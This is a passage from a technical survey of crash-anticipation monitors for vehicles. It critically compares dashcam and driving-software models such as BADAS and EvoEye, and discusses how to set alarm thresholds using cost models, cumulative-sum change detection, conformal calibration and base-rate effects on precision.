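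Because of the weights, the scores are also not probabilities of a crash. Suppose a certain kind of scene appears equally often in safe videos and in crash videos, at a time before the crash when the weight is w. The score that minimizes the loss is then w/(1 + w), which is 0.43 for a scene 0.3 seconds before the crash, 0.23 at 1.2 seconds and 0.02 at 4 seconds, although half of these scenes come from crash videos in each case. The weighting therefore works like a prediction window with a gradual cutoff.

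*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* criticises giving every frame of an accident video a label of 1. Risk varies a great deal within the video, and identical labels hide this variation, which can teach a model to raise false alarms. TRAP's labels have the same problem. The weights reduce it but don't remove it.

### A fixed window: BADAS

A fixed window labels a frame dangerous only if a crash follows within H seconds, so the uneventful beginning of a crash video is labeled safe. The model's score would then be the probability of a crash within H seconds if crashes were as common in the training data as on the road, but they never are. If a model trained on equal numbers of crash and safe examples gives a score of 0.9, and in use only one moment in 10,000 precedes a crash, the true probability is about 0.09%. The window's hard edge is also artificial. With a window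 of 1.5 seconds, a frame 1.6 seconds before the crash is labeled safe and one 1.4 seconds before it is labeled dangerous, even if they look the same.

BADAS, the collision-prediction model that Goldshmidt and colleagues presented in October 2025, uses labels of this kind. Its video-processing backbone is V-JEPA2, a large network that Meta trained by hiding parts of general video clips and having it predict an abstract description of the missing parts. This teaches the network how scenes develop without requiring it to reproduce every pixel.

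BADAS takes 16 frames covering two seconds and divides them into 2,048 blocks, each spanning two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. The backbone represents each block as 1,024 numbers. Twelve learned queries then select the most relevant blocks, and a small network converts the result into a collision probability.

Training the backbone on dashcam video improved the model's predictions far more than adding the queries and the small network did. With a frozen backbone and a simple output layer, the model had an *average precision* of 0.707. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall, and random scoring would give about 0.5 on a test set that is half crashes. Training the backbone raised average precision to 0.928, and adding the queries and the small network raised it to 0.939.

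Goldshmidt and colleagues also trained the model with three different windows. The last column of the table assumes that half of their test clips were positive, as in Nexar's test set.

| Window | Precision | Recall | Mean lead time | Average precision | Implied share of safe clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.792 | 0.896 | 3.1 s | 0.930 | 24% |
| 1.5 s | 0.785 | 0.939 | 3.9 s | 0.931 | 26% |
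| 2.0 s | 0.741 | 0.964 | 4.6 s | 0.925 | 34% |

The implied false alarms support the choice of a 1.5-second window. Lengthening the window from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds raised recall by about four percentage points and the share of safe clips flagged by about two. Lengthening it further to 2.0 seconds raised recall by under three points and the share of safe clips flagged by about eight.

Average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, hardly changed. A longer window labels more frames as positive, which raises scores overall and increases the number of alarms, much as a lower threshold would. The test does not show that the model learned to recognise danger earlier. Testing that would require comparing the three versions at the same false alarm rate.

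The lead times are also suspiciously long. Training with the one-second window treated every frame more than a second before the crash as safe, yet the first alarm came an average of 3.1 seconds before the crash. Some of these alarms may reflect danger that was already visible, but others are probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash, which commonly inflate lead times.

On Nexar's test set, BADAS had an average precision of 0.86 when trained on 1,500 public videos and 0.91 when trained on about 40,000 videos. A forward-collision warning system had 0.58. Goldshmidt and colleagues call that system industrial, but it is an open-source camera project that detects objects and lanes and raises an alarm when an object comes within a set distance. It has no radar, so its score is weak evidence about the warning systems carmakers install.

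Much of the gap between BADAS and UString, a dashcam model from 2020, may come from the data and the test procedure rather than from UString's design. UString had an average precision of 0.48 in the same test as BADAS, slightly worse than chance. It reached 0.73 in the experiments for *VAGNet*, which used Nexar's training and test split but prepared the clips differently.

Nexar sells the larger model, so it has a commercial interest in these results. Vay, which operates remotely driven cars, announced an early partnership in March 2026 to build BADAS into its fleet (Vay, 2026).

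### Predicting when the crash will happen

*Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, also from October 2025, replaces the single score with 20 scores, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. Each score is an estimate of whether the crash will happen in that tenth of a second. The researchers, from Wuhan University, the Zhongguancun Academy and the ride-hailing company Didi, wanted a target that depends only on the time of the crash, which annotators can mark precisely.

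The encoder processes the latest five frames, half a second of video, together so it can detect movement as well as position. It condenses each frame into one list of features and keeps the five lists separate and in time order. A decoder then applies 20 *time queries*. The query for 0.7 seconds ahead, for example, combines the features most useful for judging whether a crash will happen at that moment.

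For a crash 1.2 seconds away, the 12th label is 1 and the other 19 are 0. If the crash is more than two seconds away, all 20 are 0. With a_k as the score for the correct tenth of a second, the loss is

loss = −(1/20) [10 log a_k + Σ log(1 − a_j)]

where the sum runs over the other 19 scores. The factor of 10 compensates for there being at most one positive label among 20. The monitor raises an alarm when any of the scores passes the threshold.

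This alarm rule depends on the highest of the model's 20 scores, which drops as the timing of a crash becomes less certain, even if the crash itself is certain. If the model could tell that a crash was coming in exactly 0.5 seconds, its best score for that moment would be 1. If a crash was certain but equally likely in any of ten tenth-of-a-second intervals, the best score for each would be 0.53, and with all 20 intervals equally likely it would be 0.34. The timing is usually uncertain early in a developing accident, so the rule tends to delay the alarm. Pooling the 20 scores would reduce this problem.

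The researchers ran an ablation, removing parts of the model, to show when the new target helps. They used the ego-involved accidents in CAP, a large video collection, and averaged recall over all thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| Model | Recall at the crash | Recall 0.5–1.0 s before | Recall 1.5–2.0 s before | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, one risk score | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.54 s |
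| Five-frame encoder, one risk score | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.73 s |
| Single frames, 20 time scores | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.46 s |
| Five-frame encoder, 20 time scores | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.86 s |

Without the five-frame encoder, using the time scores as the target improved detection of the crash itself but made prediction worse. Recall fell at every distance before the crash and the lead time shrank by 0.08 seconds, though the researchers call the effect on prediction "limited gains". With the five-frame encoder, the same target helped at every distance. A plausible reason is that predicting the moment of impact requires a good estimate of speed, which is hard to get from features extracted one frame at a time.

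Even the complete model improved recall most in the last second before the crash. Against GSC, the best earlier method in the comparison, it raised recall from 0.42 to 0.67 at 0.5–1.0 seconds, but only from 0.20 to 0.21 at 1.5–2.0 seconds. Mean lead time rose by just 0.05 seconds.

### The same model under stricter limits

The study's most useful experiment tests the complete model under different limits on false alarms. As before, the figures are averages over every threshold that stays within the limit, and a missed crash counts as a lead time of zero.

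| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Recall 0.5–1.0 s before | Recall 1.0–1.5 s before | Recall 1.5–2.0 s before | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.59 s |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.86 s |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.44 s |

The 1.59-second average without a limit is weak evidence of the model's skill. The researchers count only alarms that come after the annotated start of the anomaly, which is 1.86 seconds before the crash on average. A monitor that sounded all the time would therefore score 1.86 seconds, and the 1.59-second average includes thresholds so low that the model sounds almost constantly.

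At a limit of 1%, the model almost never warns more than 1.5 seconds ahead. A car travelling at 54 km/h needs about 1.3 seconds of warning to stop with automatic braking, so most of the remaining alarms would come too late to prevent an impact at that speed.

Even a 1% false-alarm limit is not strict. For the recall figures, the researchers measured false alarms on half-second segments, or 120 a minute, so a 10% rate means 12 flagged segments a minute and a 1% rate means about one. Neighbouring segments may belong to the same alarm, but the researchers describe more than one false alarm a minute as unacceptable to drivers.

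A related approach predicts a separate time-to-collision for each road user. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-HRPT*, train a network in the driving simulator CARLA to output both an expected time μ and a variance σ² that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. They combine the two into a risk value:

R = 1 / [(1 + σ²)(μ + 0.1)]

The risk value R is high when a collision is close and the network is confident about its timing. The system marks a significant risk when R exceeds 0.3 and the confidence, 1/(1 + σ²), exceeds 0.7. With a confidence of 0.8, this happens once the expected collision is less than about 2.6 seconds away. The rule makes explicit what is implicit in the 20 time scores, but it has the same bias towards late alarms, because uncertainty about timing lowers R even when a collision is certain.

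### Reading the driving software's own signals

A dashcam model has to work out from pixels where other vehicles are and where they are going. An automated driving system has already estimated this and has also planned its response. A monitor with access to these signals could therefore notice that the car has detected a hazard but is not slowing down. Some earlier monitors used internal information from a single model, such as the attention maps of a driving network. *EvoEye*, from July 2026, combines signals from four parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software:

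- the positions, headings and speeds of detected obstacles
- the paths that the software predicts for them
- the path planned for the ego vehicle
- the steering, throttle and brake commands

A small network encodes each of the four kinds of signal, and another merges the results into a description of the current moment. A recurrent network then processes the last ten descriptions and outputs the probability of a collision within three seconds. The whole monitor has about 35,000 parameters, compared with about 300 million for BADAS, and takes 6.3 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor.

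The researchers took the three-second window from studies of seat belts that tighten before a crash. They caution that three seconds may not be enough time to avoid the crash.

The tests in CARLA covered vehicles cutting in and braking on a motorway, and vehicles turning across the ego vehicle's path as it crossed a junction. Apollo processed simulated sensor data through its own perception software, so the monitor's input contained perception errors, as it would in a real car. The table shows what share of frames in the last three seconds before a crash each monitor flagged, with thresholds set for false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames.

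| Monitor | Motorway, 5% | Motorway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoEye*, before further training | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| Safe-distance rules (RSS) | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |

SelfOracle is the image-reconstruction monitor that learns only from normal driving. The two bottom rows are fixed formulas, which perform worse when a car cuts in suddenly because distances and speeds look ordinary until then. *EvoEye* was the most sensitive monitor in every column, but it had an advantage because it was trained on crashes from the same two situations in which it was tested.

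The researchers counted a crash as detected only when a monitor flagged enough consecutive frames. With one frame required at the 5% setting, SelfOracle detected 97% of the motorway crashes and *EvoEye* 81%. With ten required, or about half a second, SelfOracle detected 12% and *EvoEye* 35%. SelfOracle's score evidently crossed the threshold only briefly, and a monitor that triggers the brakes on any single frame would react to many such crossings.

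At the 1% setting with three consecutive frames, *EvoEye* detected 83% of junction crashes but only 33% of motorway crashes, of which the test set contained just 25. Among detected crashes, the mean lead time was 2.1 seconds at junctions and 2.0 seconds on the motorway. That would be enough for automatic braking in town.

The false alarms would still be a nuisance. At the rate of about 20 frames a second implied by the data, a 1% false-alarm rate means the monitor would wrongly flag about 12 frames a minute. If these came in runs of ten, it would raise slightly more than one false alarm a minute, much like the dashcam model under its 1% limit.

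The case for combining all four signals is weaker than the overall results suggest. At the 1% setting, a version that used only the predicted paths of other vehicles had an F1 score of 0.27 on the motorway and 0.66 at the junction, compared with 0.22 and 0.64 for the full monitor. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which was as much as 0.13. The full monitor had the highest AUC in both situations. Planning and control signals alone had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.94, so the car's own response contains information about danger, but much of it may duplicate information from the surrounding traffic.

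### Searching for the monitor's mistakes

*EvoEye* also includes a way to find useful new training examples. After each simulated drive, it calculates the average gap between the monitor's scores and the correct labels. It then tends to create new drives similar to those where the gap was large. If it has already tried many drives of that kind, it is more likely to pick a random one elsewhere. After every ten drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates the gaps.

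Five rounds of targeted search raised recall on the motorway from 47.0% to 53.9% at the 5% setting and from 17.6% to 22.0% at the 1% setting. Adding the same number of randomly chosen drives raised recall to 51.2% and 21.6%, so most of the improvement came from having more data. At the junction, targeted search added about one percentage point, while random drives slightly reduced recall.

The search helped more with crashes that the original monitor had missed. On the motorway at the 1% setting, the monitor flagged 1.7% of the dangerous frames in these crashes before the extra training and 13.9% afterwards. Training on random drives raised the figure only to 5.3%. Searching for the monitor's mistakes therefore seems worthwhile for rare kinds of crash, although the monitor still missed most of these dangerous frames.

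### Dashcam models in 2026

Nexar applied a similar idea to real driving. To build BADAS-2.0, described in *Beyond the Beep*, the company ran its first model on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the highest-scoring clips to human annotators. Clips that the first model had wrongly scored high became difficult negative examples for training. This process and targeted searches for rare situations, such as fog or animals on the road, increased the training set from about 40,000 videos to 178,500.

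On Nexar's test set, average precision rose from 0.925 to 0.940, averaged over predictions made 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the event, as in the challenge. The false alarm rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6% of safe clips, with no loss of recall. The drop in false alarms matters more to a driver, but the model was tested on only one two-second window per clip. At the same rate, a minute of separate two-second windows would still produce more than one false alarm on average. Ordinary driving should produce fewer, since many of the safe test clips contain abrupt movements.

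The first version of BADAS was also too slow to warn anyone in time. It took 2.5 seconds to process each two-second window, most of it spent preparing the video, whereas the median human alert comes 1.7 seconds before impact. The second version takes about 35 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

*Beyond the Beep* also tests the models on 888 clips of rare or difficult situations. BADAS-2.0 warned before 91.3% of the events, up from 85.5% for its predecessor. It did worst with animals, warning before 79% of those events, and those warnings came only 0.84 seconds ahead on average. Animals often enter the road with almost no notice, which limits how much earlier better software could warn.

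Across all the difficult clips, the mean lead time fell from 1.43 seconds for the first BADAS to 1.31 for BADAS-2.0. Nexar's researchers attribute the shorter lead times of their larger models to a selection effect, because a better model also catches events that develop late, and these lower the average. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the large BADAS-2.0 model still has the lowest average when missed events count as zero. It averages about 1.20 seconds, compared with 1.22 for the first BADAS and 1.28 for a smaller version of BADAS-2.0. Catching additional events could only have raised this average, so the large model must also have warned later about some events that the others caught. Reducing false alarms may have made its warnings slightly later.

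In November 2026, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini published the newest successor, *BADAS-3.0*, which describes a billion-parameter model that estimates collision risk from one forward camera and predicts the car's speed and possible future paths. They trained its risk score partly on collision labels and partly, through *distillation*, on the scores of BADAS-2.0. Using the predicted paths to avoid a collision is separate from the model's warnings.

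| Model | Average precision, one window per clip | Average precision, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| BADAS-3.0 | 0.949 | 0.892 |
| BADAS-2.0 | 0.940 | 0.876 |
| First BADAS | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, fine-tuned | 0.889 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 0.706 | 0.638 |

The last two are general models that answer questions about video, adapted to this task. All five models did worse when they scored successive windows, which is closer to how a monitor works in a car. The third BADAS improves only slightly on the second, and on the difficult clips the two are almost level, at 0.994 and 0.995. BADAS-3.0 retains nothing from one two-second window to the next, so a cyclist who disappeared behind a van three seconds ago no longer affects its score.

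*VAGNet* (April 2026), which is outside this family, had the highest average precision in its own comparisons on four dashcam datasets. Earlier systems typically detected up to 19 objects in each frame and analysed them one by one. *VAGNet* passes the whole frame through VideoMAE-V2, a video model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of clips. On the Nexar data, replacing an older image network with VideoMAE-V2 raised average precision from 0.63 to 0.81. *VAGNet* uses plain cross-entropy without time weights, so this gain, like most of the gain in BADAS, came from a better video backbone rather than a more refined training target.

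Such backbones require a lot of computation, but much of it is redundant. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, found that in the later layers of VideoMAE-V2, the representations of neighbouring moments were almost identical (similarity 0.97), while those of different places in the picture were much less alike (0.30). Merging the representations across time halved the computation and cut the processing time from 12.7 to 7.2 milliseconds per clip. Average precision on the Nexar data fell only from 0.748 to 0.744.

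Zhou also switched off half of the units in some of the network's layers, keeping the most important ones. The model could still rank dangerous clips above safe ones, with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.53 when the units were chosen at random. But as Zhou removed units, the scores shifted before the ranking failed. An alarm threshold chosen for the full model may therefore be wrong for a compressed one, even if the compressed model ranks clips just as well.

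## Setting the alarm threshold: earlier warnings against false alarms

The same risk score can produce early or late warnings, depending on where engineers put the threshold. To choose it, they need an estimate of the harm from each kind of failure and a rule that turns a noisy score into an alarm with the least total harm.

### Pricing misses, false alarms and delay

Let M be the price of a crash without a useful warning, F the price of a false alarm, and c the price of each second between the deviation onset and the alarm. The cost of a drive is then

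cost = M × (missed crashes) + F × (false alarms) + c × (seconds of delay)

An alarm that comes too late to act on counts as a miss. All that matters is how bad each error is relative to the others, so engineers can work with a judgement such as "one missed crash is as bad as 1,000 needless alarms".

The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on the losses from a crash and from responding to an alarm. Wu and colleagues give an example from a chemical plant, where it costs $1,000 to clean a distillation column after it foams over and $200 to throttle a valve in time. Responding to a correct alarm also costs $200, so a warning system breaks even with four false alarms for every correct one, a precision of 20%. Wu and colleagues put the limit at five false alarms, which leaves out the $200 for the correct one. In general, the break-even precision is the loss from responding to an alarm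 divided by the loss that a correct response prevents. If a chime does a thousandth as much harm as a crash and always prevents one when it is right, it breaks even at a precision of 0.1%. Hard braking does more harm than a chime, so it needs a higher precision.

The usual cost in early classification, which Renault and colleagues set out, is simpler. With t as the time of the decision and λ as the price of each second, it is

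loss = (1 if the answer is wrong) + λt

This form does not suit a car, because t counts from the start of the recording. Suppose λ is 0.01 per second and the same hazard appears 30 seconds into one drive and 20 minutes into another. If the alarm comes two seconds after the onset in both, the delay penalty is 0.32 in the first drive and 12.02 in the second. After 100 seconds, the delay penalty equals the penalty for a wrong answer, so the policy with the lowest total penalty is to guess before then. The formula also penalizes waiting in safe drives, where waiting does no harm, and it requires one final answer per recording, whereas a monitor in a car has to keep checking for hazards throughout the drive.

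Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2022), in *When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?*, adapted early classification to recordings with no set end. They measure delay by the time left before the event. The monitor makes a separate prediction for each future moment, and the horizon η is the time remaining until that moment. Predictions start at a maximum horizon, beyond which there are no warning signs, and stop at a minimum horizon, after which a warning is useless. The share of the usable time already spent is

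u = (η_max − η) / (η_max − η_min)

For a car at 54 km/h with automatic braking, the minimum warning time is about 1.3 seconds. If the maximum is 5 seconds, a warning 3 seconds before the crash comes after 54% of the available time has passed, however long the drive has lasted. Since nobody knows the crash time during the drive, the method trains a separate classifier for each horizon. Achenchabe and colleagues developed the method for predictive maintenance, and it assumes that the warning signs of an event stay the same over time.

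One alarm rule, adapted from *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020), compares the expected penalty for acting now with that for acting later. Suppose a pedestrian has a 30% chance of stepping into the road, and a false alarm carries a penalty of 10. Sounding the alarm now has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 10 = 7. In half a second, it will be clear whether she has stopped. If she has not, the delay carries a penalty of 15, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and waiting is better. At a higher speed, the same delay might carry a penalty of 40, which raises the expected penalty for waiting to 12, and the alarm should sound at once. A fixed probability threshold would treat the two cases alike because the probability is 30% in both.

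### The cumulative-sum rule

Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, does not require a crash time. It assumes that the scores follow one probability distribution, f₀, until an unknown moment and another, f₁, from then on. In a car, that moment would be the deviation onset. The aim is to raise the alarm soon after the change while keeping false alarms rare.

If engineers know how likely the change is at each moment, they can look for the rule that minimises

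P(alarm before the change) + c × (average delay)

where c is now the price of one time step relative to a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (2008) uses a cost of this kind. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the best rule, if a change is equally likely at every step, is to compute the probability that it has already happened and raise the alarm when that passes a threshold. Without such knowledge, the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning, and the theory uses the average time to a false alarm in normal operation instead. This is the more natural measure for driving, where the onset may come at any point in a trip.

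The best-known rule for this second case is the *cumulative-sum rule*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe how it works. For each new score x, the monitor computes how much better the score fits the distribution after the change than the one before it:

ℓ(x) = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

It adds this evidence to a running sum, which it resets to zero whenever the sum would become negative:

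W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W₀ = 0

The alarm sounds when W reaches a limit b. Without the reset, an hour of calm driving would build up a large negative sum, which a new hazard would have to cancel out before the alarm could sound.

Suppose the scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean is 0 in normal driving and 1 after the deviation onset. The evidence from a score x is then x − 0.5. The table shows eight successive scores with a limit of 5.

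| Score | Evidence | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 1.6 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2.2 | +1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | +1.4 | 3.8 |
| 1.8 | +1.3 | 5.1 (alarm) |

A threshold of 3 on single scores would have given no alarm, but the running sum passes its limit because four of the last five scores are high.

With a limit of b, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b scores. The average delay after the change is approximately b/D, where D is the average evidence per score once the change has happened. (D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions.) For a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5. At ten scores a second, this gives:

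| Limit | Approximate delay | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 s | 15 s |
| 10 | 2 s | 37 minutes |
| 15.1 | 3 s | 100 hours |

Each extra second of delay multiplies the guaranteed average time to a false alarm by about 150. The guarantee is conservative because, under these assumptions, a standard approximation puts the true average at about six times the guaranteed one, or nearly four hours for a limit of 10.

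A threshold on single scores is far slower than the cumulative sum to detect such a small shift. To keep false alarms about 100 hours apart, the threshold would have to be 5 standard deviations above normal. After the onset, a score that high would take 53 minutes to appear on average, compared with 3 seconds for the cumulative sum to raise an alarm. If the scores suddenly shifted by 5 standard deviations, the single-score threshold would need only about two scores and the cumulative sum about four. A monitor could sensibly run both, with the cumulative sum for slowly developing trouble and the single-score threshold for sudden danger, such as a car that shoots out of a side street.

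### How the delays compare with human alert times

The delays in the table are measured from the onset, whereas human alert times are measured back from the crash. The defensive-driving annotators in Goldshmidt and colleagues' study would have reacted a median of 1.7 seconds before impact. If the score began to rise only then, a limit of 5 would leave 0.7 seconds of warning, and with the two stricter limits the alarm would typically sound after the crash.

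A monitor with a limit of 15.1 would match the annotators only if its score started rising 4.7 seconds before impact. That would have been possible in Tempe, where the woman began to cross about six seconds before the car hit her, but rarely in the dashcam accidents whose visible anomalies began an average of 1.86 seconds before the crash.

A better score would shorten the delay, but a different alarm rule would not help much. Xie and colleagues cite proofs that, for independent scores with known distributions, no rule with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than a slightly modified cumulative sum. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift in the score. With a limit of 15.1, a shift of two standard deviations cuts the delay from 3 seconds to 0.8, while a shift of half a standard deviation lengthens it to 12. The score would have to shift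 by about 2.7 standard deviations to trigger an alarm 0.4 seconds after the human alert time, which would leave the 1.3 seconds that automatic braking needs at 54 km/h.

A single demonstration can make detection look faster than it is. Xie and colleagues show a run with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, in which a limit of 2 detects the change after 60 observations. The worst-case average delay for that limit is about 250 observations, so the run was lucky. Lowering the limit to 1 produced a false alarm long before the change.

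Because real drives have a finite length, engineers may prefer to limit the chance of any false alarm during a drive. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a minimum delay under this limit that applies to any detector when the drive is long. If the detector in the example above may give a false alarm in at most 1% of one-hour drives and must catch 90% of the changes in time, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 15 scores, or 1.5 seconds. This minimum grows with the logarithm of the drive's length, so doubling the length adds less than a tenth of a second.

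The theory above counts each frame as fresh evidence, although neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It therefore overstates the benefit of processing 30 frames a second instead of ten, which would appear to cut every delay to a third. In an extreme case, the score changes once a second and the monitor reads each value ten times. By chance alone, the score reaches 2.01 or higher in 2.2% of seconds. One such value, read ten times, would add at least 15.1 to the sum and set off the alarm. False alarms would then come at least once every 45 seconds on average, instead of once every 100 hours.

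### Change detection for trajectory predictors

Self-driving software predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the errors in these predictions can serve as a score. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, were the first to apply change detection to these errors on several real driving datasets. They created the changes by moving one position in a neighbouring vehicle's recorded path so slightly that the path still looked normal. On ApolloScape, a collection of urban traffic recordings, this raised the average error of one predictor from 1.68 to 4.15 metres.

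They then compared alarm rules at the same average time to a false alarm, with 10,000 trials each.

| Rule | Delay in samples |
|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, both distributions modelled in detail | 3 |
| Cumulative sum, simple bell curve after the change | 5 |
| Cumulative sum, simple bell curves before and after | 8 |
| Distance from a moving average | 15 |
| Chi-square test | 50 |

The first row is the least realistic, because engineers cannot know in advance how the errors will be distributed in a situation the software has never met. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that requires only the distribution of errors under normal conditions and an assumed minimum shift κ. With a true shift of 2.5, the rule worked when κ was 1 and failed when it was 5 or 10. For bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, the average evidence per score after the change is 2.5κ − κ²/2, which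 is 2 for κ = 1, zero for κ = 5 and −25 for κ = 10. Engineers should assume the smallest shift that would matter, because the sum stops rising if the assumed shift is too large.

The delays are measured in samples, so their length in seconds depends on the sampling rate. A three-sample delay lasts 0.3 seconds at ten samples a second and 1.5 seconds at two. The ApolloScape test also averages each error over six predicted positions, so the car has to wait six samples to calculate it, apparently on top of the reported delay. Because the changes were small edits to recorded paths, the test measures how quickly the rule detects unreliable predictions, which may not lead to a crash.

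In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (March 2026), Guo and Su found that prediction errors switch between a low and a high mode even when nothing is wrong, and that the high mode tends to last for several time steps in difficult traffic. A cumulative sum that treats these errors as independent can therefore raise a false alarm at a busy junction.

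Guo and Su's method groups the errors into blocks of 50 and looks at pairs of consecutive errors, which carry information about how the modes follow one another. It measures how far the pairs in each block differ from those in normal driving, subtracts a small allowance for noise and adds the result to a running sum. They report delays 15–35% shorter than those of the best earlier rule. The next table gives the share of normal cases that each method flags when it catches 95% of the changes.

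| Traffic | 2024 cumulative sum | Block method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41% | 24% |
| Mixed urban | 48% | 31% |
| Dense urban | 56% | 39% |

The improvement is consistent, but these false alarm rates are still very high. The blocks also add delay. The published algorithm can raise an alarm only at the end of a block of 50 errors, which takes about 5 seconds at ten errors a second, so the alarm for a change just after a block starts has to wait almost 5 seconds. Guo and Su report worst-case average delays of about 17 but give no unit. The unit cannot be samples if the experiments used separate blocks of 50, so the blocks may have overlapped or the delays may be in another unit. When the methods had no information about the errors after the change, the simpler, older rule with an assumed shift did just as well as the block method, with a delay of 16.4 compared with 16.7.

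### Conformal calibration

The cumulative-sum guarantee depends on knowing how normal scores are distributed. *Conformal calibration* needs only a sample of normal drives. Engineers record n of them, note the highest score in each and sort these n values. For a false alarm rate of at most ε, they set the threshold at the k-th smallest value, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If the next normal drive comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the k-th value is at most ε. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, whereas SelfOracle's threshold is right only if a Gamma curve fits the errors.

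The surgical-robot monitor described earlier uses such a threshold, the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19, so the false alarm rate is 5%.

That 5% figure is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For any one set, there is a 13.5% chance that the rate is above 10%. More runs reduce this uncertainty and allow stricter limits. For example, limiting false alarms to one normal drive in 1,000 requires at least 999 normal runs.

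The calibration uses no crashes, so it can't measure recall. Engineers could instead calibrate on recorded crashes, taking the highest score in each before the last moment when a warning would still be useful. With 99 crashes, a threshold at the tenth-lowest of these scores would miss at most about 10% of similar future crashes. That threshold would then determine the false alarm rate. One threshold can meet the targets for both missed crashes and false alarms only if the score separates crashes from normal drives well enough.

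The guarantee also fails if engineers treat frames as independent examples. An hour of video at ten frames a second yields 36,000 scores, but they all come from one driver on one route in the same weather, so engineers can learn little from them about scores on a different trip. Using only the highest score from each drive avoids this problem, unless the drives themselves are too alike, such as 100 commutes by the same car.

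A change in conditions breaks the guarantee more directly, because the new drive no longer comes from the same source as the calibration drives. SelfOracle's false alarm rate more than doubled when the light and weather changed, and a conformal threshold calibrated in sunshine could have the same problem. A new camera or a software update can also shift the scores.

Engineers can recalibrate the threshold for each driving condition, such as snow, if they have enough drives recorded in that condition. Or they can use a threshold that rises after each false alarm and slowly falls otherwise. An adjusting threshold can keep the long-run false alarm rate near its target, but it makes the monitor less sensitive after a run of false alarms, which may be when the weather has made the road more dangerous.

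### What the base rate does to precision

As the earlier example of 1,000 drives showed, precision falls with the base rate. If a share π of drives is dangerous, and the monitor has recall R and flags a share F of normal drives (F no longer stands for a price here), then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

TRAP, the detector trained on cut trajectories, had a recall of 90% for odd driving and flagged about 23% of normal drives. Its test did not measure crash prediction, so the table applies these figures to four base rates only as an illustration.

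| Dangerous drives | Precision | Alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in 100 (TRAP's test) | 75% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 256 |
| 1 in 3,550 (crashes in the SHRP 2 study) | 0.1% | 900 |
| 1 in 53,000 (US police-reported crashes) | 0.007% | 14,000 |

The third row uses the SHRP 2 counts of crashes and trip files given earlier. The last row assumes ten-mile drives and uses official US totals of roughly six million police-reported crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles, or one per 530,000 miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the risk for any one car is up to about twice as high, but precision would still be below 0.02%. The SHRP 2 crash rate is much higher partly because its cameras also recorded minor crashes that nobody reported to the police.

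Counting near-crashes as correct alarms raises precision to only 0.3%, because SHRP 2 recorded a combined 4,254 crashes and near-crashes, or about one per 1,300 trips.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the SHRP 2 crash rate, a monitor with 90% recall could flag only one normal drive in 3,900. If drives last 15 minutes, that is one false alarm in nearly 1,000 hours. Meeting this limit may not delay warnings much, since going from 100 to 1,000 hours between false alarms adds less than half a second in the cumulative-sum example. But that example assumes independent scores with a known distribution. With real video, a false alarm is more likely to come from a scene that resembles the start of a crash for several seconds, and adding up scores from more of these similar frames will not correct the error.

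### Can early classification work on a continuous stream?

Wu and colleagues' case against early classification centres on misleading scenes of this kind. Besides the prefix problem, in which a harmless pattern begins like the target, they describe two others. In the *inclusion problem*, part of the target often occurs by itself, as "light" does outside "lightweight". In the *homophone problem*, two unrelated events look the same in the sensor data, as "flour" and "flower" sound the same.

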